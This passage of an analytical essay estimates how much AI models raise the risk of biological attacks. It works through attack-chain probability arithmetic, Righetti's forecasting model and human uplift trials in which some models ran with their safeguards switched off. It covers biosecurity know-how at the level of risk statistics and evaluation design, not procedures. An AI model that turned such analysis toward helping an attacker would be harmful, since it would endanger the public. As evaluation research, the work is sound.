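In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from data on millions of similar drivers, and a physicist can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a theory of how asteroids move. Neither method works for extinction by AI, so the estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers. Skilled forecasters offer little help, because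 skill at predicting elections may not carry over to events so rare that nobody can check the predictions.

This objection is somewhat weaker for biological attacks, because there are records of small attacks and laboratory accidents to start from, and researchers can test some of the steps towards an attack, such as whether novices can do the laboratory work. The forecasts are still hard to check. A forecaster who gives 0.3% for 2028 and one who gives 0.03% will both almost certainly see nothing happen, so the year's outcome will barely distinguish them. Righetti also notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

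One reply is that a decision about a safeguard implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, but would slow medical research enough to cause 100 extra deaths a year. It would save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if the yearly chance of the epidemic without it is above 0.008%. A government that rejects the safeguard and says that the probability is unknowable is acting as if the chance were below 0.008%, unless it has some other reason for the choice.

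This arithmetic shows what a decision assumes, but it does not settle the objection, which is about how far the numbers can be trusted. It gives no reason to believe that the true chance is above or below 0.008%. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that governments should prefer policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as better outbreak detection, which would also be useful against natural epidemics. But some decisions have no such option. A developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't, and the drawbacks of each choice depend on how likely misuse is.

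A second reply is that ranges show where experts differ. In the influenza dispute, writing out the steps revealed that the disagreement depended on the value of one laboratory's precautions, which people can then investigate. A median of 0.3% on its own reveals much less about why experts disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against single figures given without reasons, and it gives policymakers good grounds to ask for the range and the assumptions before acting on a number.

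### Checking a rough estimate

Even a rough estimate can be compared with others. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that releasing the weights of models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. He was comparing this with a world where nobody releases such weights and the models whose weights companies keep private have high-quality safeguards.

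One reader compared Greenblatt's guess with the historical toll of epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year from 1900 to 2023. At the 2025 population, that rate would mean about 2.36 million deaths a year, and Greenblatt's guess would add about 4% to that. The reader didn't claim to know whether the guess was too high or too low.

The distribution behind the modest-looking 4% is heavy-tailed, so a few enormous events account for most of the average. If the 1918 influenza killed 50 million people, a common estimate, it alone accounts for about three-quarters of the average. Natural epidemics are also the wrong baseline for judging how much AI changes the risk of attack. An extra 100,000 deaths is a fiftyfold increase over the 2,000 a year that Righetti expects from lone attackers.

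If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people, Greenblatt's guess of 100,000 expected deaths a year implies one such epidemic every 25 years, or 4% a year. That is well above the 1.5% that the median expert gave even with highly capable AI. At 1.5% a year, the average epidemic would have to kill about 6.7 million people to match the guess. This is possible, since the survey asked about any epidemic that kills more than 100,000. Defending or disputing the guess therefore requires estimating both how often such epidemics would happen and how many people each would kill.

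## From help with one step to the chance of a completed attack

An attack causes its harm only if every step in a sequence, called an attack chain, succeeds. A trial may show that an AI system helps people with one step, such as working out why an experiment failed. How much that help adds to the risk depends on the other steps and on whether the people who get past that step can complete the rest.

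### How the chances combine

If an attack has k steps that must all succeed, its chance of success is

P = p1 × p2 × … × pk

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Seven steps at 50% each succeed together about 0.8% of the time. The table shows what happens to that figure when someone gets help.

| Change | Chance of completing all seven steps | Multiple of the starting chance |
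|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1 |
| One step becomes certain | 1.6% | 2 |
| Three steps become certain | 6.3% | 8 |
| Every step rises from 50% to 60% | 2.8% | 3.6 |

Making one step certain adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a completed attack, but doubles that chance. As long as the other probabilities stay the same, raising the chance of any step raises the chance of a completed attack by the same proportion. For instance, the 5% rise in the first section could come from an AI system that raises the chance of one step from 40% to 42%.

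If attackers complete a step with probability p without help, then help with that step can multiply the chance of a completed attack by at most 1/p. Perfect help raises that chance by a quarter if attackers already manage the step 80% of the time, and a hundredfold if they manage it 1% of the time. So the effect of an AI system's help depends heavily on whether it helps with the hard steps or with the ones that attackers could already do.

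Some steps offer several routes, any of which will do. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pk)

Anterola and colleagues give the example of a hacker who can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each works 10% of the time, a hacker who tries both gets in 19% of the time. A step that succeeds only 1% of the time is no longer much of a barrier once someone finds another route that works 10% of the time, because trying both succeeds 10.9% of the time.

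The same formula applies to repeated attempts. An attacker who gets three independent tries at each of the seven steps has an 87.5% chance of passing each step and a 39% chance of completing the chain. The 39% is too high, because someone who fails for lack of skill will probably fail again for the same reason, and every attempt takes time and money and risks discovery. But the 0.8% is too low for a persistent attacker, because it applies only to someone who gives up at the first failure.

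### The bottleneck argument

Many sceptics accept that AI systems give useful information but argue that information was never the main obstacle. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera grants that a language model can help with research and planning, but argues that most of the remaining steps are physical and require equipment, perishable materials and judgement that people acquire over years at the bench. Someone working in secret also can't safely call a technician when a machine drifts out of adjustment, as an ordinary laboratory can. Olvera uses the same arithmetic of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and concludes that even if a model helps with some of them, the overall odds "will remain extremely low".

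The chance of a completed attack will remain low for any one attacker. However, doubling a very small chance of success still doubles the expected harm. Olvera's arithmetic shows that a completed attack is unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI has little effect on the chance of one.

A better version of her argument is about which attackers fail at each step. Suppose that of a hundred would-be attackers, fifty can do the planning, ten of those fifty can also do the laboratory work, and nobody else can do either. The chain succeeds 10% of the time, which is 50% for planning multiplied by 20% for laboratory work among those who got that far. If an AI system then makes planning easy for everybody, the success rate for planning doubles to 100%. But the fifty people this adds all fail in the laboratory, so the success rate there falls from 20% to 10% and the total stays at 10%.

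Whether an attack has a true bottleneck is an empirical question. If people who can do the hard steps can usually do the easy ones too, help with the easy steps adds little to the chance of a completed attack. It adds more if abilities are uneven, so that some people who have the practical skills can't plan. The truth presumably lies between these cases, and a trial that tests only one step can't establish where.

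Completed attacks are also more likely than multiplying the average chances suggests, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the others succeed about 46% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, yet about 5% of attackers complete all seven, more than six times the 0.8% in the table. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because those who reach the later steps are better than average. Righetti warned his reviewers about this error, which he called the "multiple-stage fallacy", and added that people also hesitate to give any single step a suitably high or low probability.

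The bottleneck argument also depends on how hard the laboratory work is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for SecureBio (October 2026), argues that people who cite "tacit knowledge", the know-how that is hard to write down, are lumping together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without, and learns to carry out a procedure and recognise its common failures in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The paper accepts that this kind of judgement is a real barrier, but argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills.

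In support, Jia and colleagues point to the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition to engineer biological systems. Most of those people had teachers and working laboratories, so their success is weaker evidence of what a person could do alone in a garage. Olvera notes that novices in the Active Site trial did badly, with success rates below 8% on the basic workflows. Much depends on the claim about the simplest path, which is hard to debate in public because the details that would settle it are dangerous.

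Jia and colleagues leave the effect of AI to a later article, and their argument doesn't straightforwardly imply that AI adds more risk. If laboratory inexperience is a weak barrier, novices' baseline chance of success is higher than most people think, but AI has less room to raise it at that step. AI could raise the success rate at most a hundredfold if novices already pass the step 1% of the time, but only fourfold if they pass it 25% of the time.

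### Righetti's model, factor by factor

Righetti interviewed specialists who disagreed strongly about how difficult the laboratory work is, though many agreed that no single step blocks every attempt. His model, the source of the 0.15% baseline used so far, covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an attack as successful if it starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He divides the world's potential attackers into three categories and estimates four quantities for each. The ranges are his 90% credible intervals, which means he gives a 90% probability that the true value lies inside.

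| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money for equipment | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Share able to make a known virus | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Share of those not caught or otherwise stopped | 67% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
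| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

"Science graduates" here means people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The central values come from Righetti's table of baseline results. The ranges come from his more detailed estimates, which sometimes differ slightly from the table. For example, the detailed estimate of the able share of the last group is 0.05%.

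He has the best evidence for the number of people. He starts from American records of degrees and wealth and scales them up to the world.

He estimates the share of people able to make a virus by comparing several weak sources. Twelve experts in an earlier study gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. Answers from specialists and superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute imply about 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for science graduates. Error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, suggest about 13% and 0.02%. His own figures, 20% and 1%, are a judgement within the range of these estimates.

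The third row allows for everything that could go wrong outside the laboratory, including discovery by the police. Righetti starts with the success rates of terrorist plots and other crimes, which suggest that novices in general have about a 20% chance of success, and then adjusts upwards because a novice who had managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable.

The estimate of how many people would try is the weakest of the four. Righetti counts roughly two cases in the past thirty years in which someone with a science degree might have chosen a contagious agent if one had been within reach, which gives about 0.01 per million people a year. He also uses attempts to assassinate American presidents as a comparison, and these occur at about 0.1 per million. Public records also miss plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. They show about one incident involving the poison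 ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told him the true rate was above ten a year.

He sets the two remaining factors equal for all three groups. He estimates that a release has a 20% chance (10–40%) of becoming an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average (100,000 to 10 million). The 20% estimate draws heavily on private conversations with experts, so outsiders can't fully check it. He bases the death toll on natural epidemics.

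Righetti's results tables label the third row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which would mean the opposite. The label appears to be a mistake. His detailed section gives almost the same figures as success rates, and only that reading comes near his totals. If 67% of the doctorates and 26% of the others were stopped, about 306,000 people would be able to carry out the work and escape detection. If those are the shares who get through, the number is about 124,000, or 98,000 with the lower figure for the last group. Righetti reports 89,000. The difference that remains is unsurprising, because he takes his totals from simulations, and the middle result of a simulation rarely equals the product of the central inputs. (His summary table also has 33% where the others have 26%, and his text mentions 50%, but 26% fits his results best.)

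Multiplying down the columns gives the yearly chance of an attempt by a capable person in each group: 0.60% for people with doctorates, 0.16% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. The total is 0.81%, and a fifth of that is 0.16%, close to his published 0.15%. About three-quarters of the baseline risk therefore comes from the 150,000 people with doctorates, who are less than a thousandth of the model's population.

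### What AI changes in the model

Righetti then supposes a trial shows that, with AI, the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months rises from 1% to 11%. He also supposes that AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory, and that no developer has added safeguards in response.

He makes several other changes based on his own judgement. He doubles the share of people with doctorates who are able, to 40%, and raises the share for everyone else to 1%. He also doubles the number of people without doctorates who would try, because more people may attempt something when they hear that it has become easier. He doesn't change the share who avoid being stopped. AI would help with this step too, but the newcomers would be less able than the few who had succeeded before, and he assumes that the two effects cancel.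 The hundred attackers in the earlier example show the same effect in an extreme form.

| | Doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and not stopped, before | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,000 |
| Able and not stopped, after | 40,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | about 1.13 million |
| Yearly chance of an attack, before | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% | 0.81% |
| Yearly chance of an attack, after | 1.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

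These figures again come from multiplying the central values, and a fifth of 5.7% gives an epidemic risk of about 1.1% a year. Science graduates account for two-thirds of the increase in attacks and the specialists for only an eighth. Doubling the share of the 150,000 specialists who can do the laboratory work adds 30,000 capable people, while raising the share of the 20 million graduates by ten percentage points adds two million. The number of capable people grows by a factor of nine in this calculation and eleven in Righetti's simulations, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold because the newcomers are less likely to attempt an attack than the specialists who dominated before.

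His published results, with those of eleven reviewers, are as follows.

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Righetti, with AI help | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Reviewers, with AI help | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

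Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. He uses $8.75 million per death, a figure from the American emergency agency FEMA, and dividing the rounded results gives about $8.3 million. The sum leaves out illness and economic damage. (GovAI's web summary of Righetti still shows older estimates, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths a year, which explains why people quote different numbers for the same work.)

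The reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters. Their medians support his estimates less than the table suggests, because the reviewers had read his reasoning in a draft before giving their own figures. Some of their individual ranges didn't overlap. One reviewer expected AI to have a stronger effect than others did, and another didn't expect it to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker.

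Nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption that more people would try. If the shares of people who are able rise as Righetti supposes but nobody becomes more willing, the yearly chance of an epidemic reaches about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. He reasons, sensibly, that someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months is more likely to start than someone who expects 1% after a year. But some reviewers found this too speculative and declined to raise the number of people who would try.

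In Righetti's tests, the two factors strongly reinforce each other. Raising only the science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, leaves the toll below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only the share of graduates who would try, to one per million, leaves it below 33,000. With both changes, it exceeds 100,000.

The scenario also assumes that the AI system helps a lot. Righetti estimates that about half of the attackers give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those willing to spend a month, about a third would last three months and a twelfth a year. The surveyed forecasters' median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success rose from 0.8% after three months to 7% after twelve. Even if AI made success certain for everyone who kept going for a year, only about 8% would succeed overall. To reach 11%, it must help people who would otherwise stop sooner.

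Righetti adds the ten percentage points from his imagined trial to the able share unchanged. But the trial's volunteers have three months, a budget and a payment for succeeding, while he estimates that two-thirds of attackers would have quit by three months. The ten points may therefore overstate the gain, unless the attackers who continue longer gain considerably more than the volunteers do.

However, the model omits larger groups, states and attacks with agents that don't spread, so Righetti regards it as closer to a lower bound on total biological risk. He also estimates the risk if AI helps to find new pathogens. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only a little further, to 1.3% (0.17–14.6%), but deaths rise to 52,000 a year (4,000–985,000). This is mainly because he now assumes that an average epidemic would kill 10 million people.

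### Medians and averages

Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are medians from 100,000 simulation runs. Expected harm is a mean, which can be far above the median for a heavy-tailed quantity.

Righetti's appendix gives the example of an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths (Righetti gives 1.4 million, apparently a slip), and 96% of that comes from the worst case. Someone who described this risk by its typical outcome of 10,000 deaths would miss nearly all of the expected deaths.

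Natural epidemics are heavy-tailed too, as the 1918 influenza showed. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

Righetti doesn't report the averages of his simulations, but we can estimate them if we assume that the results follow a lognormal curve, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. The ratio of the average to the median is then

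exp(σ² / 2), with σ = ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.29

where the limits are those of the 90% interval. For the baseline, the limits of 146 and 35,000 give a σ of about 1.67 and a ratio of 4.0. The ratio with AI help is 4.1. The published medians don't lie exactly where a lognormal curve through the published limits would put them, so the table shows the average both ways.

| Deaths a year | Published median | Average, from the median and the ratio | Average, from the interval alone |
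|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| With AI help | 14,000 | 58,000 | 79,000 |
| Difference | 12,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |

The averages are roughly four to six times the medians. They also exceed the 3,750 deaths a year in the first section, because there we treated the chance of an epidemic as known. It might be 1.4% or 0.02%, and the higher values raise the average more than the lower ones reduce it.

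For anyone who reasons from expected harm, using the averages instead of the medians can reverse a decision. Suppose a safeguard would remove the whole increase and cost society $200 billion a year. At $8.75 million per death, the difference between the medians is worth about $105 billion, which is too little to justify the safeguard. But the difference between the averages is worth about $440 billion to $610 billion, which easily justifies it.

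But the averages are less reliable than the medians. Under the lognormal assumption, about half of each average comes from the highest 5% of results (for the baseline, those above 35,000 deaths a year). Nobody has good evidence about that part of the range, and a slightly different curve would change it a lot. In Righetti's appendix, a lognormal curve running from 100,000 to 10 million deaths has an average of 2.7 million, which falls to 1.7 million if he rules out anything above 10 million. A reader who thinks a lone attacker could never cause the worst epidemics should therefore set a maximum death toll and recalculate the average. Using the median would also lower the figure, but by an amount unrelated to that belief.

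## Measuring how much AI helps: the trials and their results

Righetti's estimate of the risk with AI help starts from an imagined trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11%. The largest real laboratory trial found no increase that large, but cheaper tests have given far more alarming results, so people who rely on different tests can form opposite impressions of the same models.

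| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Whether a model answers hard biology questions correctly | Whether a person would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or manage to act on a right one |
| Written plan | How experts grade plans that people write with and without the model | Practical skill, access to materials and the persistence to keep going |
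| Laboratory trial | Whether people complete real procedures with harmless stand-ins | Buying equipment, avoiding discovery and joining the steps into one project |

### Questions on a screen

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the troubleshooting test on which o3 matched the best team of virologists. Each question lists several statements, and a model scores only if it picks every true one and no false one. Human experts average about 22%, even on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude models went from below the experts' level to comfortably above it within a year. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations.

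A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that can't solve a problem is unlikely to teach someone else to solve it well. A high score is harder to interpret, because experts wrote the questions in technical language and a novice may not know what to ask. The tests also become less useful as models improve. By May 2025 Anthropic considered this one saturated, because even its previous model had beaten the experts, so the company could learn little about a new model from a passing score.

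In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long task under one of these conditions. The AI users could consult several models from early and mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

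| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A biological coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times. Both are large effects, and they probably differ because 4.16 is a ratio of odds, as the paper's label for the interval suggests. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% is odds of about 0.053 and 17% is about 0.205, which is 3.9 times as high. Rounding probably explains the remaining gap between 3.9 and 4.16.

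The comparison with experts is less reliable. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. On a third test, of molecular biology, the experts still scored higher, 32.5% to 25.3%. The written results also come from many answers by only ten people.

AI made no difference on Long-Form Virology, a design task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on. If so, part of the benefit on other tasks came from AI helping participants find the right source, and AI may add less for someone who already has it. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weak evidence in either direction.

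On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the AI-assisted novices. In molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. Novices who deferred more to the models did better, so some of the gap probably comes from people overruling correct advice. A more trusting user might therefore get more from the same models than the trial measured. But blind trust is riskier in the lab, where a wrong answer can waste weeks of work.

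### Plans on paper

Experiments with written plans began in 2023, when three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to work out how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible". The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine.

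Two studies published in early 2024 added the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. At the research institute RAND, Mouton and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people, with varying experience of biology and language models, to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. The graders' scores for the plans did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI's early-warning study made the same comparison using GPT-4 and 100 people, half with biology doctorates and half undergraduates. It also found no statistically significant improvement.

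*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a critical review by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, examined these studies together with a short report by Anthropic on its Claude 3 models. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" but did not state how many people took part or whether the effect was significant. The review counts this as a non-significant result, though its own table marks the significance as unclear. The three studies that included a comparison with the internet were not fully independent, because the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on all of them.

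Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that fears about AI and biological attack went beyond the evidence. They were right that the early claims lacked a proper comparison. They also called for studies linking access to information with the later steps of an attack, having found none. But the studies they reviewed used models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so their conclusion about risk was soon out of date. Researchers in several of those studies had warned that better models might give a different result.

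In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report that accompanied the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon Scientific the year before, scored the plans against a detailed list.

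| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a multiple of 5 or more would indicate significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. But the internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have reached a multiple of only 4, and the upper threshold could not be met. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it could not be met either, because the largest possible gain was 75.

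In this case the flaw did no harm, because Anthropic considered 2.53 too close to its lower limit of 2.8 to rule out the danger. But a multiple measured this way depends heavily on the weaker group's score. Anthropic gives the internet-only score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If that is the uncertainty in the average, the true score could be anywhere from 12% to 38%, and Opus 4's multiple anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3, even ignoring the uncertainty in its own score. If the 13 points are instead the spread between participants, the average is known to within about 4 points, and the multiple's range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 3.0, which still includes the 2.8 limit.

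Putting 2.53 into the expected-harm formula as a rise in P would also be a mistake. Every plan, including those written with Opus 4, contained critical failures, so a score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. A plan could improve from 25% to 63% and still fail at the same point. Anthropic says it is unsure how such test results translate into real-world risk and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Anterola and colleagues found too little public evidence on biology to support a numerical limit.

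Few companies had published anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and reports such a trial at only one, Anthropic. It lists none for OpenAI, presumably because it doesn't go back as far as OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

Anthropic later ran a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 related to its next safety level, which at the time of Opus 4 concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. It repeated the trial for Claude Opus 4.6 and added one on creative biology. *Section 2* reports that participants' work averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 seems to have helped slightly less than Opus 4.5, although a difference of one failure could easily be chance. Even with Mythos Preview, nobody produced a complete protocol.

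There are still few of these trials compared with automated tests. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026 (CB stands for chemical and biological), urges Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants and to develop new ones with third parties. It notes that Anthropic already assumes several of its models can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so the company now concentrates on whether models can replace or speed up experts. That assumption gives Anthropic less reason to run another trial with novices.

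### Novices in the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. The trial found no evidence that Claude helped, but even the people without AI did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to improve their results. Anthropic took the strong performance as a hint that practical know-how is less of a barrier than many people think, but stressed that the trial was tiny and the tasks easy.

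The much larger trial by Active Site had the opposite problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost everyone failed, with or without AI. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Righetti is one of the paper's senior authors.

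The organisers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. A computer program then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

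For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The organisers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. They could read online forums but could not post in them or email anyone for help. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

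Hong and colleagues specified in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

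The AI group did slightly worse on the main result, but with only nine successes in total, different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates (with AI to without) runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it.

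The best evidence of a benefit comes from the task of growing cells. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the second row would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the corresponding figure is 2.5%, but that comparison is less reliable than the figure suggests because having AI might have affected attendance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average.

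To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. The model allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit happens to match that of the main result.)

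The same statistical model estimates a ratio of only 1.32 for completing the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the typical-task ratio of 1.42 across the sequence's three tasks would instead make completion 2.9 times as likely. The estimates differ because the typical-task ratio is a prediction about tasks in general, while the core sequence consists of three particular tasks, and the AI models helped with some parts far more than others.

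AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Getting further matters for a persistent attacker, who could continue beyond eight weeks. It matters less if AI gives no help with the step that stops people, as with the hundred attackers in the earlier example.

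Between the second and the eighth week, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements that a chatbot can only describe. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

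The trial could understate how useful AI is to an attacker, because participants could use the models only during sessions and a better-trained user might have got more from them. It could also overstate AI's usefulness, because the laboratory and its materials were already in place, some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

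### Where the AI-assisted novices went wrong

The trial seemed at first to support the view that practical skill is the main barrier. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock and a suitable method for joining them, then join them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. This suggested that the models had helped novices choose the materials, but that many lacked the skill to join them.

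Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge that interpretation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and a colleague, working at SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants whom the original analysis had counted as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones.

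| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the practical part. On the new count, 12 of 29 (41%) did. More than half of those who requested materials failed before manual skill could matter, at a stage done entirely on a computer. The models often gave wrong advice at that stage, which fits Hong and colleagues' own finding that the AI group requested materials sooner but was no more likely to choose correctly.

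The 41% is probably too high for novices in general. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able at the bench, and some of the others might have failed even with the right materials. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they cannot show whether people were worse off with a model's bad advice than with a search engine. SecureBio had already argued that practical know-how is a weaker barrier than people claim, and the new analysis supports its position. Still, the notebooks are better evidence of what participants did than their requests for materials are.

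Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much worse. If a newer model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This is an upper estimate for this group, since it assumes perfect advice and gives everyone the success rate of the 29. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026, so the size of any gain is unknown.

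## Reading a result that cannot be told from noise

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and novices without it. Their data don't support the much stronger claim that AI made no difference.

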